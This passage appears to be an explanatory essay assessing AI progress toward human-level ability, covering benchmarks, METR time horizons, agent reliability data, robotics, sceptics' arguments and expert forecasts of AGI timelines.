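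The results were uneven, however. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, but Kan and colleagues judged it bad at software engineering. Unevenness alone doesn't put a machine below the human level, since a person who was excellent at law and biology might also be a poor programmer. But it matters for definitions like Kurzweil's, which require expert ability in every field at once. The test also leaves out industries such as government and real estate, because its makers wanted to focus on the fields where they expect the most from advanced models.

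### Original ideas

In November 2026, AI wrote proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a famous conjecture in theoretical computer science open since the late 1970s. Aaronson described the result that month in a blog post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

VP ≠ VNP concerns two similar quantities, the determinant and the permanent. For a grid of numbers with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger grids, both are sums of many more products. A 20-by-20 grid has 20!, or about 2.4 billion billion, of them. The determinant has a shortcut because its minus signs let a computer simplify the grid row by row, which takes only a few thousand steps for a grid this size. The new proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. The number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it grows faster than any fixed power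 of the grid's size.

Anthropic released a proof on 23 November, and OpenAI later released its own. Both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks every step. Aaronson's post also covers a new method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, another problem open for decades. The three computer scientists who published the method wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". OpenAI has announced further results on old problems in geometry, cryptography and complexity.

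Kapor doubted in 2002 that a machine could put ideas together in new ways, and in mathematics, at least, he was wrong. No model could have copied these proofs from its training text, because nobody had found them before. They may well combine techniques that mathematicians already knew, but most human proofs do that too, and combining ideas is what Kapor doubted a machine could do.

He could still say he meant the whole range of human imagination. People had chosen these problems long before, and a program can check whether a proof is correct. Both conditions make the work easier for a machine to learn.

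### Work that no program can mark

Developers now train models heavily by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. A computer can grade millions of attempts at mathematics and code, but it can't easily grade a choice of research topic, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was good.

METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, has tried to measure how much this matters. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of its new tests. In one, models designed evaluations of AI systems, which is the work METR's own staff do, and the staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

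Newer models are better at designing evaluations, though. METR rated models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". The bar must be somewhat lower than the level at which the work would be useful. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on this type of work to remain hard to establish, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these abilities as getting harder to measure.

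Today's systems no longer lack originality in general. They are weak at judging what is worth doing, and the evidence for this comes from a handful of tests that people had to score by hand.

### How long a system can work alone

METR is best known for its time horizon measure, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then have AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds on half its attempts. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a job that would take a person two hours, though the model itself may not take that long.

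On METR's original chart, the horizon doubled every four months. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including the times for tasks that no person had finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. But at that doubling rate, a factor of 2.3 equals only about five months of progress, so it hardly affects a forecast of when models will reach a given horizon.

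The chart's narrow scope is a bigger difficulty. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that the benchmark measures software engineering, but people often share the chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large fraction of knowledge workers.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides figures from real work. Its researchers give tasks to AI agents, which are models that can run programs and take many steps on their own, and OpenAI estimates how many the agents finish without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these results:

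| Time the task would take a person | Finished in March 2026 | Finished in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assigned. The figures understate the improvement if researchers handed over harder work as the agents got better, and overstate it if they learned which tasks to keep for themselves. Success also depended a lot on the type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

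Agents that fail more than half the time can still be very valuable. In response to a hypothetical question, the median OpenAI researcher was willing to give up 40% of the team's staff to keep the agents.

### The difference between half the time and four times in five

The figures in the table allow a rough estimate of how reliable the agents are. Suppose the two groups of tasks take three and six hours. In March the odds of success were 23 to 77 on three-hour tasks and half as good on six-hour tasks. If the odds go on doubling each time a task gets half as long, they become even at about 55 minutes and reach four to one, or 80%, at about 13 minutes. In October the odds fell by only about 37% from three hours to six. The same calculation then gives:

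| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length at which agents succeed 50% of the time | 55 minutes | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Length at which agents succeed 80% of the time | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

The 50% length doubled about every five months, nearly as fast as on METR's chart, while the 80% length barely moved. The bottom row is shaky because it extends a curve to tasks far shorter than any in the data, but a more detailed comparison supports it.

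The technology writer Ramez Naam made that comparison in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which is probably the year's best sceptical argument. He set workplace data from OpenAI and Google beside an estimate of how the best models would do on METR's tests. At the start of September, the estimated length of task they would complete with 80% success was 26.7 hours. This was 133 times the figure for real work at OpenAI (about twelve minutes) and 177 times the figure at Google (about nine minutes). Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% length grew much more slowly from June to October than the well-known forecasts implied.

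Naam blames the way researchers build benchmarks. They need tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong, so they end up with unusually clear-cut ones. A request from a colleague is often vague and depends on things everybody in the office knows. Dreyfus and Kapor made a similar argument about unstated knowledge, but they had to rely on examples because they didn't have measurements like Naam's.

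Naam also responds to several objections. One is that Anthropic, which has published much less data of this kind, may be far ahead, and another is that some of the assigned tasks may be impossible. If one task in five could not be solved, or not without asking somebody a question, even a perfect agent could not score above 80%, however short the tasks were. People also ask for help and abandon bad ideas, and without the same measurement for them, it is hard to say how far a twelve-minute result falls below human performance.

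Still, other evidence points in the same direction. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried six models on its staff's tasks and that none met the standard it expects of employees. The six included the two highest-scoring models on Epoch's index of benchmark results. METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5.2, another Anthropic model, was a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

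### Learning after training

A language model normally stops learning when its makers release it. It can still use what is in the conversation and write notes to read later, but its weights don't change. A new employee who makes a mistake in the first week has usually stopped making it by the third month without having to write down everything they learned, while an AI system in the same office would have to rely on its notes. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, similarly says that models reach their best performance on a task quickly and then level off, while people go on adapting.

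AI systems have become far better at learning within a single session. François Chollet, an AI researcher who had long criticised language models for relying on memory, created the ARC-AGI series of tests to measure how well a system handles problems it has not seen. The third version consists of small games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things and scores better by using fewer moves. When it came out in March 2026, people could solve all the games, but the leading models scored below 1%.

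A few months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, and 99.9% with a harness adapted to the company's own system. Voss considers the gap a reason to ask what the higher figure measures. The difference is probably due to memory. OpenAI reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6, did better on these games with two settings, one that let it keep its earlier reasoning and one that condensed a long history. If the same is true of Astra, its lower score partly reflects the loss of earlier reasoning. Keeping notes is an ordinary part of solving a problem, so the higher score seems a fair measure of what the whole system can do, although playing a game that takes an hour is very different from learning a job over months.

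The systems also need far more examples than people do. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by about age thirteen, while Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times as much. This matters less than it seems to for skills that people have written about at length, because a company can train a model once and then copy it, but it matters much more where few examples exist.

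### Robots

Physical skill is the clearest example. Companies could train language models on the internet, but no similar store of data records what hands feel as they work. Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, argued in a 2025 essay that humanoid robots would not learn dexterity from videos of people doing chores, although several companies hoped they would. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and video records none of their signals.

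Kapor's argument about tacit knowledge is much stronger for robots than it was for the Turing test, because a robot needs more than what people have written about wet glasses to pick one up.

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta until late 2025 and left to start a company that builds other kinds of models, extends the argument to intelligence in general. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes deliver about two million bytes a second to the brain, the child has received

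16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes.

That is roughly as much data as all the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. LeCun concludes that text alone can't lead to human-level AI and that machines must learn how the world works from video and other sensory data. The arithmetic is correct, but people who are blind from birth receive none of this visual data and are as intelligent as anyone else. Much of what the eyes deliver must therefore be repetitive or unnecessary for thinking, so the argument is better at explaining why robots are clumsy than at showing that text isn't enough for human-level AI.

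Recent results show that robots are still clumsy. In a contest that Stanford researchers ran a year ago, in 2025, robots in a realistic simulation attempted 50 household tasks, and the winning team scored 26% even with credit for partly finished work. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had not trained in. Earlier household robots could not do this, but the robot still made mistakes that a person would not.

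Driverless taxis are the main exception. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, now provides hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week in American cities. But a car has only a few controls, and it needs to avoid objects, not handle them. According to Voss, Tim Dettmers, a researcher who works on making AI hardware more efficient, thinks that collecting enough data for robots that handle objects will be too expensive for many uses.

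### What today's sceptics argue

Marcus makes the most complete case. According to Voss, he thinks that language models are unreliable, can't really reason, and have no common sense, no grasp of meaning and no theory of mind (the ability to work out what other people believe and want). Dreyfus blamed the early failures on symbols and rules, but Marcus wants to bring them back in hybrid systems that combine neural networks with symbolic AI. Developers have gone some way towards this. When a neural network finds a proof and Lean checks it, or a model writes a program and runs it, part of the work is symbolic.

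Marcus has also been right about some dates. In 2025 a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional company has an agent that is "great" at helping with AI research by the end of that year. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Marcus wrote that he seriously doubted it. As late as March 2026, OpenAI's agents were finishing fewer than a quarter of two-to-four-hour tasks, though their success rate doubled over the next seven months. Marcus's argument that progress is merely steady has held up less well. He pointed out that GPT-6 Astra's record score of 169 on Epoch's index in September 2026 did not break from the existing trend, but in November Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, which Epoch's newsletter of the 11th described as above the trend.

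Mitchell argues that advances in narrow AI don't automatically add up to general intelligence. Dreyfus called the assumption that they do the first-step fallacy. Her argument fits a champion chess program much better than a model that can also write a contract. She also believes that human intelligence is inseparable from emotion, desire and a sense of self, and Kapor said nearly the same in 2002. That may be true of people without being true of everything that can do their work. Proving VP ≠ VNP, for example, doesn't seem to have required emotion, desire or a sense of self.

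Chollet's older criticism was that language models retrieve and recombine what they have seen, and fail at problems that need real abstraction. In 2024 he said that the field's focus on them had delayed AGI by five to ten years. His criticism grew out of the earlier complaints about brittleness. It described the models of the time well, but his own games are now evidence against it.

Other objections are new. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI with electricity, which took decades to change how factories worked. It argues that organisations adopt technology slowly, especially where a mistake could hurt somebody, and that a system can do well on a test without being reliable enough to use. This argument is more about AI's effects than its abilities. If it is correct, a machine could reach the human level in 2029 and most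 offices might look much the same in 2031. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that METR's more open-ended tests were a welcome change and that he was not surprised that models did badly on them.

Dettmers disputes Kurzweil's premise about hardware. Nvidia's Hopper chips were three times as fast as the previous generation but used 1.7 times the power. The next generation, Blackwell, was 2.5 times as fast as Hopper but used 1.7 times the power and twice the chip area. Speed per unit of power therefore rose about 1.8-fold with Hopper and 1.5-fold with Blackwell, and Blackwell's speed per unit of area rose only 25%. In December 2025, Dettmers predicted that AI progress would stall by 2027. It did not stall in 2026, perhaps because chips are only one source of progress. Developers have also spent more and found better methods.

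Many researchers share some of these doubts. In a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of 475 respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would lead to AGI. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow* reports that a growing number of researchers regard language models as a dead end and want new designs. But the survey question was about a method, not a date, so someone could answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI by 2029 from a method not yet invented.

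### People who changed their minds

The best-known convert is Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). In 2018 he still argued that Google's translation program understood nothing of what it translated. In a 2023 interview he said that he had thought machines with human abilities were very far off, and that language models had made some of his core beliefs collapse. He was shaken partly because the networks behind them were much simpler than he had expected a thinking machine to be.

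Benjamin Todd, who writes about the future of AI and was not a sceptic, also decided that he had been too cautious. His *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared forecasts with what happened over the previous eighteen months. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and most things they promised within six months took between six and eighteen.

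Some people have instead moved their predictions later. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of *AI 2027*, had named 2027 as the most likely year for AI that writes software entirely by itself. In January 2026 he moved that prediction to the early 2030s and his prediction for superintelligence to about 2034, saying that progress was "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* quotes the risk expert Malcolm Murray, who said that many others had made similar changes "as they realise how jagged AI performance is". But by November, according to Naam, updates from Kokotajlo's group were again projecting a singularity fairly soon.

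### Expert forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which reports its survey of April and May 2026, uses a demanding definition of AGI. A system on the market must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every occupation that is not mainly physical, and cost no more than five times as much as that professional. The panel predicted when more than half its members would agree that such a system exists.

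| Who | What they expect | When |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's experts | AGI as defined above | 80% chance before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| Panel's superforecasters | The same | 80% chance before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Kokotajlo, January 2026 | Superintelligence | About 2034 |
| Kurzweil | AI with expert ability in every field | 2029 |

The experts also gave a 25% chance that AGI would arrive by 2039, if it arrives this century at all. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, so the median expert must consider Kurzweil's date very unlikely. The reason may be the word "every" in the definition, since one difficult occupation is enough to delay the date by years. Clumsy robots can't explain it, because the definition excludes physical work.

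*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) objects that even the slowest scenario in the panel's earlier question about 2030 described something close to AGI. That wording could have pushed answers towards faster progress, though the objection concerns a different question.

The panel's own record suggests the opposite error, underestimating progress. The experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would have an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours on METR's tests. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The experts also expected the horizon to pass eight hours in about 2030, but it did so in 2026 if the estimate of 26.7 hours that Naam discusses is anywhere near correct.

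Some researchers expect much faster progress than the panel. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, written for Defense One in November, Croxton (2026) reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. Superintelligence usually means AI far better than people at nearly everything, a higher standard than human-level AI. They argue that AI is already speeding up AI research, which might create a loop in which each system helps to build a better one sooner. There is some evidence that the loop has begun. METR estimated in November that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, but the published study was so heavily redacted that outsiders can't check the most important part.

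Much of the disagreement over 2029 depends on whether forecasters trust the benchmarks or the workplace data. By Naam's figures, OpenAI's agents could do twelve-minute tasks with 80% reliability in September 2026. Doing a full eight-hour day's work that reliably would require a 40-fold increase in task length, or a little over five doublings. At the pace of METR's chart, this would take until the middle of 2028. If task length at 80% reliability keeps doubling only about every eighteen months, as the rough calculation from OpenAI's success rates implies, it would take until about 2034. Getting there by the end of 2029 would require a doubling about every seven months.
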